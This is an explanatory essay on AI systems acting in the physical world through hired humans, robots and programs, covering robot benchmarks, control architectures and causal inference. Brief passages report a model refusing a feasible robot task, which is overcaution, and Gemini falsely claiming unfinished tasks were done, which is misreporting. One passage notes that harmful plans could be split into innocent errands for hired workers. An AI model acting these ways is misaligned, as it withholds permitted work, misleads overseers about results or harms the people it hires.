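Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) used robots where Project Vend had used people. The company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Over one day in August 2025, each team tried to make a four-legged robot bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass. The teams first used the manufacturer's controller, then a control program of their own, and finally tried to write a program that would make the robot fetch the ball without a human operator.

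The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half the time. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team got stuck until the organisers gave it a hint. The team without Claude wrote its control program faster, but that program showed the operator only occasional still images, while the other team's streamed live video. The experiment involved only two teams on one day, so it can't establish how large the benefit is in general. Anthropic notes that its employees use Claude every day, so losing it may have disoriented them more than it would other people.

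In this first phase, people did much of the work of turning the model's help into movement. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in a laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The table gives the total time for the four tasks both human teams had completed.

| Who programmed the robot | Total time for the four tasks |
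|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.1, the model used in 2025, had failed on its own at a preliminary step, connecting to the robot. The tasks in both phases used an off-the-shelf robot, so nobody had to work out how it should move its legs.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't bring the ball back. Its program moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball in roughly the right direction, but with poor control. Neither human team had written a program that succeeded at this either, but people using the hand controller learned to nudge the ball back gently, correcting it when it went off course. A researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to do the whole task, so the robot was capable of it.

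A mishap in the first phase shows why this kind of correction matters. The team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot in time. The command was open-loop, meaning it ran to its end whatever happened on the way. A closed-loop program would have kept measuring the distance to the table and stopped the robot.

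The main advantage of writing software over giving directions is that a closed-loop program lets the robot correct itself during a movement without any message from the model. But the programmer has to anticipate what will go wrong. The team with Claude trained its detector on green balls, and the robot initially had trouble when its green ball lay on the green fake grass.

### Hiring strangers through a website

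The human helpers in Project Vend were part of the experiment, but RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents find strangers to hire. According to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*, an agent can search profiles, post a task, select applicants and manage the payment. RentAHuman's page *Hire humans for any task* suggests sending someone to inspect a storefront or collect a package, and advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Clubic points out that one can't tell from the number of profiles how many people have been paid.

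Two studies counted the tasks on offer. One of them, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), collected 303 listings on 20 February. Of these, 99 were posted through software connections rather than the website's ordinary pages, though a person may have been behind any of the 99. The median price was $25 per worker.

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Human coders judged that 48.5% required physical action. The platforms labelled 676 listings as coming from humans, 72 as coming from agents or bots, and the rest as "other". Of the listings labelled agent or bot, 75.0% required physical action, compared with 44.7% of those labelled human. This difference would fit with software hiring people mainly for things it can't do. But the listings labelled agent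 or bot came from only 20 displayed names, nobody can verify the labels, and YeckehZaare does not regard the difference as confirmed.

Neither study shows that agents routinely get errands done this way. In the February data, 37 listings had the status "completed", but 35 recorded no worker as hired. By the end of May, requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks. The site's founder says that people who manage or use AI agents post most of the jobs, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. Four registered workers told the newspaper El País that no AI had ever given them a job. An artist hired someone in Budapest, who earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them.

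*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls for similar measurements on other platforms and over a longer period before anyone generalises from the early figures. That may be difficult for now, because YeckehZaare found the two competing sites nearly empty. Some assistant companies use people less visibly. Duckbill, for example, lets developers connect their software to its network of human workers, Vesti.bg reports. Such a network could be more dependable than an open marketplace, but public data on its success rate are lacking.

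### What a helper costs and can refuse

An AI system that hires people has to pay each time. At RentAHuman's February median of $25, plus the 18% fee that Clubic reports, one errand costs $29.50. That is cheap compared with buying a robot, but a thousand errands would cost $29,500. A robot costs less per use, so it suits work that a system has to repeat often.

People can also refuse, hesitate or stop halfway. When the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried RentAHuman, an agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages within 24 hours, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. The messages put him off, so sending more of them doesn't necessarily raise *H*.

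People are less able to refuse harmful work when they can't see what it is for. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see only the task description. A harmful plan could be divided into errands that each look innocent, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that task filters need to consider combinations of steps. A robot can't refuse a task, though its owner can switch it off.

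The other differences between direct and indirect action concern how fast and how finely a system can control what happens.

| | Directing a person | Writing a program for a machine | Controlling a body directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds per instruction, after finding someone | Slow to write, fast once running | Short if the controller is fast and close by |
| Bandwidth | A few words per second | The whole program in advance | Many motor commands per second |
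| Precision | Limited by the person's hands | Limited by the machine and the program | Limited by the machine and the controller |
| Tacit skill | The person has it | Has to be in the program or the machine | Has to be in the controller |

### Coffee and a falling cup

The London blogger's attempt suggests that making coffee suits a setup in which a model dictates steps to a person. Each step lasts several seconds or more, and the person can pause while the model processes the next photograph. The instructions can be short because the person already knows how to hold a kettle. "Fill it halfway" is enough, although nobody could write down all the muscle movements involved.

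If the cup slides off a worktop 90 centimetres high, it reaches the floor in about 0.43 seconds. At an ordinary speaking rate of about two and a half words per second, the model can say one word in that time, and the person still has to hear it and react.

Dictating the catch itself is even less feasible. Suppose, modestly, that a catch needs a force for each of five fingers, updated ten times a second. The system would then have to give about 20 numbers during the fall, which would take about eight seconds to say even if each were a single word. Sending them faster wouldn't solve the problem, because people can't set a finger to 2 newtons on request. If electrodes on the person's muscles set the forces instead, the system would be controlling a body directly.

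The person may catch the cup by reflex. If the model said "catch it if it slips" beforehand, the catch may be partly due to that instruction. "Cup caught" can therefore be in the model's reachable set if the helper has the skill and the request comes early enough. Dictation fails when the model has to supply the skill during the movement. A program running on a fast robotic hand could avoid the delay, but somebody would first have to write a program that catches cups. Opus 4.7's trouble with a beach ball suggests that this can be hard even when the machine is physically capable of the task.

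### Which goals still need a body of one's own

An AI system can achieve a physical goal through a person or connected machine when a suitable helper is available and willing, the system can describe the task in terms the helper can follow, and the work can wait for messages to go back and forth. In a city, these conditions hold for a large share of ordinary physical goals, such as cleaning floors, delivering parcels and making coffee. The system does not need its own body to achieve these goals, but a person or machine still has to do the physical work.

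An AI system can't act indirectly where there is no helper, as in an empty house. Indirect action also can't achieve goals that every available helper refuses to pursue, or that are too expensive to hire help for. Nor can it achieve goals that require a skill no available person or machine has, if the system can't put that skill into a program. An example might be a new way of handling an unfamiliar material, if it depends on corrections several times a second.

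A body of its own would help with these goals only if the system could control it well enough. It would also make the system less dependent on people's consent. That is mostly a convenience for a household robot, but it would remove an obstacle for a system pursuing a harmful goal.

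## How much of a robot's action space current AI can use

A body widens what an AI system can achieve only if the system can find and execute the actions that the body allows. A robot's action space contains every motor command its hardware accepts, including any sequence that would tie a bin bag. The effective action space is smaller, and its size depends on the success rate required. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* relays two success rates for robots running Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026: 44% for tying a bin bag and 40% for sealing a zip-lock bag. Both tasks are therefore in the effective action space if a 40% success rate is enough, but not if the robot's owner needs 90%.

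### Letting people drive the same robot

A robot may fail because its body or its controller is inadequate. One way to find out which is to give people the same controls, as *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs, 2025) did. Language models had to get a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner to bring somebody butter. They steered it with high-level commands, such as driving a set distance, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on a map or messaging a person. Three people then did the same tasks with the same commands through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout of the rooms beforehand.

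| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Highest score of the six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the parcels near the exit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which parcel holds the butter | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in stages of at most 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 100% |
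| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 40% | 100% |

Controlling the same robot, people averaged 95% on the test and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, averaged 40%. The robot was therefore physically capable of nearly everything in the test. Each model made only five attempts per task, and much stronger models have appeared since. The robot had no arms, so the test covers planning but not grasping.

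The models sometimes misjudged what the robot's body could do. They tried to take the wheeled robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Llama 4 Maverick refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its instructions explained that the robot could carry things without them. A controller can therefore leave part of its action space unused because it overlooks actions the robot can perform.

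### Ten steps at 95%

Household tasks have many steps, and a robot must complete all of them. If it completes each step 95% of the time and failures are independent, it completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

| Success per step | Ten steps | Fifty steps | Ten steps, with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 99.9% |
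| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The last column shows how much a second attempt helps, assuming that the robot notices every failure and can try again with the same chance of success. This assumption doesn't always hold. For example, a robot can't retry a task after dropping and breaking the glass it needed to move.

Real failures are rarely independent. Suppose bad lighting makes a robot fail at every step in 5% of kitchens, and it never fails anywhere else. Its average success rate per step is 95%, and it completes ten-step tasks in 95% of kitchens, compared with about 60% if failures were independent. The completion rate can also fall below 60% when one sloppy step makes the next harder, as when a robot grips a bottle at an angle that makes it hard to put down. Engineers would miss this effect if they measured each step from a tidy starting position.

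*EATR-Stereo* (2026) reports that a real humanoid robot grasped a bottle in all 20 trials but completed the whole task in only 12. Even a robot with a high success rate may need supervision. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. They add that such mistakes could be costly in a factory and fatal in a hospital.

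### From a camera image to a motor command

Most of the robots in recent tests of object handling use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and instructions and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start with a network that has learned to connect images and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots. *CLIFT* (2026), which adapts a Google model called Gemini Robotics On-Device to a humanoid, describes its set-up in enough detail to follow one cycle:

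1. Two cameras in the robot's head, one of them wide-angle, each take an image. Other sensors report the positions of the upper-body joints, the tilt and rotation of the torso, and the height of the robot's base.
2. The network turns the images, the sensor readings and the instruction into lists of numbers and combines them. If the instruction mentions a red mug, this is where the network has to connect those words to a particular part of the image.
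3. The network outputs an action chunk, which is a plan of movement for the next 1.6 seconds. It contains target angles for the arms and hands, a walking velocity and a direction to face.
4. A separate controller, trained by trial and error, converts these targets into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced.
5. When the chunk ends, the cycle starts again with new images.

Planning in chunks makes movement smoother and gives the network time to compute, but the robot reacts more slowly to surprises. If a cup slips off a worktop just after a chunk begins, it hits the floor more than a second before the network plans again.

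#### Tokens or trajectories

A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed list, but a joint can turn to any angle in its range. The simplest way to represent these angles as tokens is to divide each joint's range into bins and treat each bin as a token. With 256 bins, a joint that turns through 180 degrees has steps of about 0.7 degrees. Each step moves the end of a straight 70-centimetre arm almost 9 millimetres, which is coarse for plugging in a charger. This method also uses many tokens. An arm with seven joints and a gripper, updated ten times a second, needs 128 tokens for 1.6 seconds of movement.

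Newer methods compress the whole chunk before dividing it into tokens, so a smooth movement needs only a few. Others use flow matching, in which the network starts with random numbers and adjusts them over several passes until they form a plausible continuous trajectory. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) found in *RoboArena* that compressed tokens did better than flow matching at following spoken-style instructions, and that simple bins did worse than more expressive schemes. They tested only one type of arm, so this doesn't settle which method is better in general.

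#### A slow planner above a fast controller

A network large enough to plan a whole meal is usually too slow to control a hand, so many systems divide the work. *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes a model that plans the task, estimates progress and calls a vision-language-action model to carry out the movements. Figure uses three layers, according to *The jagged frontier gets a body* (Asséo, 2026). System 2 reasons about unfamiliar situations, System 1 turns perception into actions such as grasping, and System 0 controls balance. Figure says its System 0, a learned model with 10 million parameters, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

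How the layers communicate affects how much of the body the planner can use. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), published through the Chinese company SenseTime's AI brand, SenseNova, tested GPT-6 Astra, the model that ran HomeBody's humanoid, as a robot controller. Astra did worse when it set joint angles directly than when it specified where the hand should go and left the joints to other software, even though the hardware could make the same movements in both cases. Results improved further when Astra reviewed and corrected a vision-language-action model's proposed movements before the robot made them, but frequent reviews used a lot of computing.

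### New positions, new objects, new homes

Robots do best at tasks that resemble their training. *TAO-DA* (2026) compares several models on a two-armed humanoid. All of them first trained on the same recordings, drawn from 9,080 that people made by operating the robot remotely. On one-arm tasks, with 20 trials per condition, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded 80.5% of the time, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 82.0%, and the researchers' own model 88.4%. The researchers had an interest in their model winning, but all three scores show that a success rate of roughly 80 to 90% is attainable on familiar tasks.

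Just moving an object can make a robot less likely to succeed. In the *EATR-Stereo* tests, a humanoid completed 90% of the stages of its task when the bottle stood where it had in the demonstrations, and 70% when it stood elsewhere. The samples are small, however. With 12 complete successes in 20 trials, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

Changing the whole scene lowers performance more. *Z-sight* (2026) reports that the model Xiaomi Robotics-0's score on a simulated benchmark fell from 62.86% in clean scenes to 18.22% in randomised ones. A household robot has to cope with at least this much variety, since its owners move the furniture and buy new pans.

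Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, an independent task-by-task assessment of robots, found that few demonstrations show transfer to new objects or places, and recommends not assuming transfer that hasn't been tested. The exceptions among household tasks are folding laundry and tidying, which Physical Intelligence's models have done with new objects in homes they hadn't trained in. Unfamiliar washing machine panels and nearly full dishwashers are still a problem. The company's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on a set of difficult tasks that includes unlocking a door with a key, after training on less than nine hours of recordings for most of the tasks. Figure reported a similar rate, 56%, for complete tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes.

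Warehouses are much easier because a company can arrange the building around the robot, and the robot does one fairly simple task. In interviews with Epoch AI, roboticists put the reliability of warehouse robots that pick items or unload boxes above 99%.

Google DeepMind's newest system, Gemini Robotics 2.5, has worked in factories. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes humanoids on working production lines in Hungary and Germany taking loose metal brackets from bins and placing them on trays in the order the line needed. After a few weeks of additional training, they succeeded 96% of the time, by DeepMind's own count. This is strong evidence that a humanoid can do a useful repetitive job, but weaker evidence of generality, because the robots had prepared for that particular job. DeepMind's demonstrations have often depended on such preparation.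 Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* notes that the developers had trained the earlier version specifically for every task in its launch video.

#### A blind test at seven universities

Companies choose which tasks to demonstrate, and even careful researchers usually test a few tasks in one laboratory. To avoid these problems, Atreya and colleagues had evaluators at seven academic institutions set up scenes and write instructions of their own choosing. Each evaluator ran two robot policies one after the other without knowing which was which, gave each a progress score from 0 to 100, and recorded which they preferred. The evaluators made 612 of these comparisons and ran the five remaining policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials.

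A conventional evaluation, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy, predicted the ranking from all the trials much less accurately than the blind comparisons did. A success rate from a short list of tasks is therefore poor evidence of how a policy will do elsewhere, even if the researchers counted honestly. The top-ranked policy was a version of Physical Intelligence's π0 that uses compressed tokens. Some of the *RoboArena* researchers had helped develop the compression method, but the double-blind test made it hard for them to favour it.

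### What extra attempts can and can't fix

GPT-6 Astra, a model not designed specifically for robots, produced the most impressive results of 2026. The SenseNova report tested it without retraining in 12 settings, including robot arms, dexterous hands, humanoids and navigation. For most of the tests, the model could first study demonstrations and write itself a package of notes, reference movements and small programs. It could also take up to ten times the usual number of action steps.

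Even with the standard number of steps, Astra matched or beat the best published result in most settings. On four humanoid tasks, studying demonstrations raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. On RoboDojo, a benchmark that requires precise work with one or two robot arms, allowing more than the standard number of steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9%. Astra often noticed that an action had failed and tried something else. Without this ability to recover, a robot whose actions each succeed 95% of the time, independently of one another, would complete a ten-action task only about 60% of the time.

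Astra did worst on long tasks. Its success rates were among the lowest on BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of simulated multi-stage household activities, and on a long-distance navigation test. It had trouble tracking which subtasks it had finished. It also often failed to detect whether an action had worked, and retrying helps only if the robot detects the failure.

In simulation, a failed attempt uses only computing time. The researchers found that extra steps were much harder to use on eight real robot set-ups, where safety, wear and time all impose limits. Astra handled many kinds of robot and picked things up from a table well, but it had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. In one prototype benchmark, the simulated world keeps moving while the model computes its next action. Some of Astra's observations there were out of date by the time it acted, and it lost track of changes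 it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open.

Another experiment suggests that poor perception causes much of what looks like clumsiness. *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) had Astra control a simulated arm in 60 situations. Astra succeeded in 63.3% with camera images alone, and in 93.3% with the same arm when the researchers added software that helps it perceive the scene. Part of the gain may come from having more rounds to observe and correct. An average episode took 7.31 minutes, including about six minutes of waiting for the model. Google's Gemini, working from images alone, succeeded in 10 of the 60 situations, and in 17 of its failures it wrongly reported that the task was finished.

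Tasks that require precise contact remain hard for models like these. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) shows ten failed attempts by current models to plug in a simulated charger. To pass, a model has to get the plug within half a centimetre of the right position and about 11 degrees of the right angle. Gemini 4 Argon had the angle almost right but left the plug 15.94 centimetres away. Two Qwen models left it at exactly the same distance, which suggests that none of the three had moved the plug any closer to the target. These were single attempts at one version of the task, so they illustrate the difficulty but don't measure how common it is.

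### Moving a skill to another body

A person who has learned to use scissors can immediately use a slightly different pair, but a robot policy may fail after a much smaller change because its outputs are tied to particular joints. An instruction to turn joint four by ten degrees moves one robot's hand upwards and another's sideways, and a robot with six joints cannot follow an instruction to turn a seventh.

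In 2023, the Open X-Embodiment collaboration pooled recordings from many laboratories' robots so that one model could learn from all of them. It hoped the model would learn what different arms have in common when they pick up a cup, and so need less data for each new arm. A more recent model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, runs on both a humanoid whose five-fingered hands have 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). DeepMind also trained it on touch recordings shared between robots, and says this lets a robot use another's experience in tasks it has never faced.

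A model that can run on two robot bodies may still need further training before a skill learned on one works on the other. To show that a skill transfers without that training, researchers would have to teach a task on one robot, switch to a robot that had never done it, and report the success rate before any practice. *RoboArena* couldn't do this because all its evaluators used the same type of arm, and it lists transfer between bodies as future work.

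GPT-6 Astra can instead read a description of a robot, look at its camera images and work out commands for it, much as a remote operator would. This works with different robots because the model can leave the joint movements to other software. But its notes from demonstrations helped little with tasks unlike the ones demonstrated. Without demonstrations, it also struggled to work out how to position the robot's body to operate an unfamiliar mechanism.

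The robot's body also limits what an AI can do with it. Rachman and colleagues point out that mechanical hands are far less dexterous than human ones. If a person operating a robot hand remotely can't thread a needle with it, a better model may not be able to either.

### Moravec's paradox and the shortage of robot data

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers can easily do many things that people find hard, such as playing chess or solving equations, but have great difficulty with things that a one-year-old can do, such as recognising a toy and picking it up. Moravec explained this paradox, now named after him, by evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these abilities so efficient that people don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved more recently, so people find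 it difficult even though it may require less computation.

The paradox is a useful warning against judging a task's difficulty by how hard it feels, but physical tasks also vary widely in how hard they are for robots. Asséo and François Candelon contrast welding a car body to a fraction of a millimetre, which machines do routinely, with clearing a cluttered kitchen table, which is still a research problem. The weld is easier because it is in the same place every time. Running has also been easier for robots than handling objects. In August 2026, a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, but it couldn't stop and crashed into the barrier beyond the finish line.

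A more recent explanation concerns data. People have written down an enormous amount about algebra and chess, and language models can learn from it. Hardly anyone has recorded how hard each finger presses when opening a jar. Video shows the movement but not the forces, and the hand in it isn't a robot's. (How much a system can learn about physics just from watching is a separate question.)

Robot data therefore has to be made on purpose, usually by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images and commands. The touch recordings that DeepMind used come from a 5,000-hour dataset, which would take one person operating one robot for eight hours a day 625 days to record. Language models can train on trillions of words, most of which people had already written for other reasons, so developers had to collect the text but didn't have to pay for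 the writing. Demonstrations are a bottleneck even for a robot model that needs only a few. The SenseNova researchers found that demonstrations like those Astra relied on in simulation were expensive to collect on real robots.

### Scale, simulation or new methods

Roboticists broadly agree that robots have too little data and too little reliability. They disagree about what will fix this.

Advocates of scale expect larger models and more recordings to produce general skill in robots, as happened with language models. In a Toyota Research Institute comparison cited by Epoch AI, a model with broad pretraining matched or beat single-task models on almost every task, over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials. Robots at work could also generate data for the next model, but they have to be useful before anyone will put them to work, and the ones now in use mostly move boxes, which teaches them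 little about kitchens. The best models still need extra training for each difficult task. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, says that developers must choose between maximum accuracy at particular tasks and the ability to do many, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. That choice should be getting easier if scale alone were about to solve the problem, but nobody has published figures showing that it is.

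Others put more hope in simulation. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without breaking, and engineers can run thousands of copies at once. To prepare a policy for real surroundings, they randomly vary the simulated friction, weights and lighting so that real conditions fall within the range it has trained on. Gemini 4 Argon has made simulations easier to build, since it can generate thousands of trials from one scene filmed with real cameras. The main objection is that simulators model contact inaccurately, and contact is where accuracy matters most. A simulated ribbon doesn't crumple quite like a real one, and a policy can learn to depend on the error. Randomising the friction doesn't help if the simulator leaves out the way a bag folds. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, emphasises the transfer from simulation to reality among the field's unsolved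 problems. Simulation has been most successful for balance and walking, probably because feet touch floors in fewer ways than fingers touch objects.

One argument for new methods is that robots learn slowly. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, says that people adjust after one or two mistakes and that robots are far less efficient, The Next Web reports. More data of the same kind may not change that. One proposal is to train a network to predict how the scene will change as well as which movement to make. *Z-sight* does this, and in the paper's own tests it came first or equal first on 11 of 12 simulated humanoid tasks. On a task that involved carrying an object between tables, it scored 84.4%, compared with 38.9% for a rival. But the model was also trained on human video and humanoid recordings, so the new method supplemented scale rather than replacing it. Astra's results also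 weaken the case for new methods, because a general model beat many purpose-built robot systems without any new way of learning to move.

The three approaches can be combined, as in Gemini Robotics 2.5, which uses real demonstrations, simulated trials and shared touch data. Researchers disagree about which one robots most need, and the answer seems to differ by ability. Scale has most improved how robots understand scenes and instructions, while simulation has most improved their balance. The case for new methods is strongest for delicate contact and for learning from a few mistakes, where neither scale nor simulation has yet produced reliable results.

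Forecasts vary accordingly. Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, another DeepMind robotics director, expects robots in daily life within 5 to 10 years. Asséo and Candelon estimate that general-purpose help at home is 10 to 15 years away. Tan builds robots and Asséo invests in them, so both have an incentive to be optimistic.

### Which way generality has flowed

There is little sign so far that training on robot data improves models' performance at other things, as it should if controlling a body made them more general. In the butter-delivery test, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained specifically for robots, succeeded in 27% of attempts, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 40%. The difference is only four attempts out of 30, and the robotics model may have been based on a smaller version of Gemini. Still, the additional training didn't give it an obvious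 advantage even at controlling a robot.

There is much more evidence that learning from internet data makes AI more general at controlling robots. Vision-language-action models start from networks that learned about mugs, drawers and instructions from pictures and text. Astra went from answering questions to controlling robot arms, hands and humanoids with no change to its weights, the numbers a network learns in training. OpenAI may have included some robot recordings in Astra's training data, but they can't have been more than a small part of it.

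Robot data has contributed a narrower kind of generality, within robotics. Models trained on data from many robots can handle more objects and robot bodies than models trained on data from one, and this data supplies details of gripping that text can't. Researchers could test whether robot data also helps with tasks that involve no robot by training two otherwise identical models, one with robot data and one with the same amount of other data, and comparing them on those tasks.

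## What acting reveals that watching cannot

The test claim is that physical action lets a system check facts it could not otherwise check. A camera on a kitchen shelf might record for a year that the extractor fan runs whenever the ceiling light is on. The footage may still not show whether the light switch also powers the fan, but someone in the room could find out by flipping the switch. Flipping it is an intervention, meaning that the person sets a variable instead of just observing its value.

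### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels.

| Level | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell us about a disease? |
| Intervention | Doing | If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl gives the example of a shop where customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The shop can calculate this from its sales records, but it can't tell from them alone whether giving away toothpaste would sell more floss, since the people who buy both may just care more about their teeth. In symbols, the association is *P*(floss | toothpaste) and the effect of the giveaway is *P*(floss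 | do(toothpaste)), where "do" marks a value that somebody sets.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines all three levels using structural causal models. Such a model has hidden background variables, which take random values, and a rule for computing each visible variable. An intervention do(*X* = *x*) replaces the rule for *X* with the fixed value *x* and leaves the other rules unchanged.

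In one of their examples, somebody rolls two dice and reports only the sum *X* and the difference *Y*. A sum of 2 means that both dice show 1, so the difference is 0, and *P*(*Y* = 0 | *X* = 2) = 1. Suppose instead that a prankster writes 2 as the sum, whatever the dice show. The difference is then 0 only if the dice match, so *P*(*Y* = 0 | do(*X* = 2)) = 1/6.

### Two kitchens

In each of two kitchens, a hidden controller tosses a fair coin every hour. Let *X* be 1 when the light is on and *Y* be 1 when the fan runs. In the switch kitchen, the coin sets the light, and the light's circuit powers the fan. In the coin kitchen, each toss sets the light and the fan separately.

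| | Rule for the light | Rule for the fan | Chance that the fan runs when the light happens to be on | Chance that the fan runs after somebody sets the light to on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch kitchen | *X* = coin | *Y* = *X* | 1 | 1 |
| Coin kitchen | *X* = coin | *Y* = coin | 1 | 0.5 |

In both kitchens, a camera records the light and the fan both on in about half of the hours and both off in the rest. Any given recording is equally probable in either kitchen, so a viewer who starts out thinking the two kitchens equally likely should still think so after a year of footage.

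A robot that can reach the switch can learn more by turning the light on each hour, however the coin lands. If the fan ever stays off, the robot is not in the switch kitchen. If the fan runs in all *n* tests, the probability of being in the coin kitchen falls to 1/(1 + 2*ⁿ*), which is a third after one test, about 3% after five and about 0.1% after ten.

The robot's success also depends on which variable it can set. In a third kitchen, the coin sets the fan, and the fan's circuit powers the light. Turning on the light by hand there leaves the fan running half the time, as in the coin kitchen. Only an agent that can set the fan can tell these two kitchens apart. An agent's action space therefore limits which causal questions it can answer, as well as which goals it can achieve.

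Interventions don't answer every causal question either. Suppose half of all headaches go away within an hour, with or without aspirin. The pill may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prolong the headache of everyone who would have recovered. Either way, a randomized trial would find a 50% recovery rate both with and without aspirin. But if a patient took the pill and got better, aspirin caused the recovery only in the second case. Whether that patient would have recovered without the pill is a counterfactual question, and having a body doesn't by itself give a system the means to answer it.

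### How common such cases are

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the kitchens are a typical case. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, data from one level do not determine the answers at the levels above it. Here "almost all" means that a model with randomly chosen probabilities has zero chance of being an exception. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for the idea is "no causes in, no causes out". Collecting more data of the same kind or using a faster computer does not remove this limit.

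The theorem is about whole probability distributions, but the same gap can exist for a single sequence of events. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) points out that two models can agree on everything that has happened but disagree about what an intervention would have done.

Watching can still rule out explanations. If the footage ever showed the light on and the fan off, neither kitchen as described could be the right one. Observation can also be enough when the viewer already knows something about the causes. For example, if an electrician has said that the fan can't affect the light and that nothing else affects both, then *P*(*Y* | do(*X*)) equals *P*(*Y* | *X*), and the footage is enough to answer the question. Much of causal inference is working out which background assumptions allow this kind of step.

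*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that assumptions strong enough to support causal conclusions can't be verified statistically from the observations themselves. The electrician's information therefore has to come from outside the footage, probably from somebody who connected the wires or tested them.

### Other people's interventions

The main objection to the test claim is that language models learn from records of what other people did and what happened as a result. Their training text includes laboratory reports, repair manuals and forum posts by people who tried something and wrote down the result. Video also shows people pushing, pouring and dropping things. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still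 experimental for someone who only reads it.

They are right, and their claim is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because records of interventions are second-level data even if the system that learns from them has never moved anything. Pearl argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data cannot get beyond the level of association. This doesn't follow if the data include experiments and the system can recognise them as such.

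Lampinen and colleagues also asked whether a system could learn how to experiment by watching an expert do it. They built small simulated worlds with five variables, A to E, that influenced one another in a different pattern each time. An expert program set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. They then trained a neural network to imitate recordings of the expert. In all the recordings, D had no effect on E, even indirectly.

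The researchers then put the network in worlds where D was the main influence on E. The network ran the experiments, found the new link and used it to get a nearly optimal score. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value.

The network did much worse when the researchers removed the experiments from both training and testing. Watching the variables change by themselves helped, but far less than intervening did. So the network could learn the method from recordings, but it had to act in a new world to find out how that world worked. It also needed varied recordings. It coped well with new causal patterns after training on 1,277 different ones, less well after 428, and poorly after 195.

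In another test, the language model Chinchilla had to find out which of an object's properties (colour, shape or texture) earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, but only two of the three properties appeared as answers. Chinchilla could then identify the third property by experimenting, but only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. The researchers had picked the best of ten prompts for each condition.

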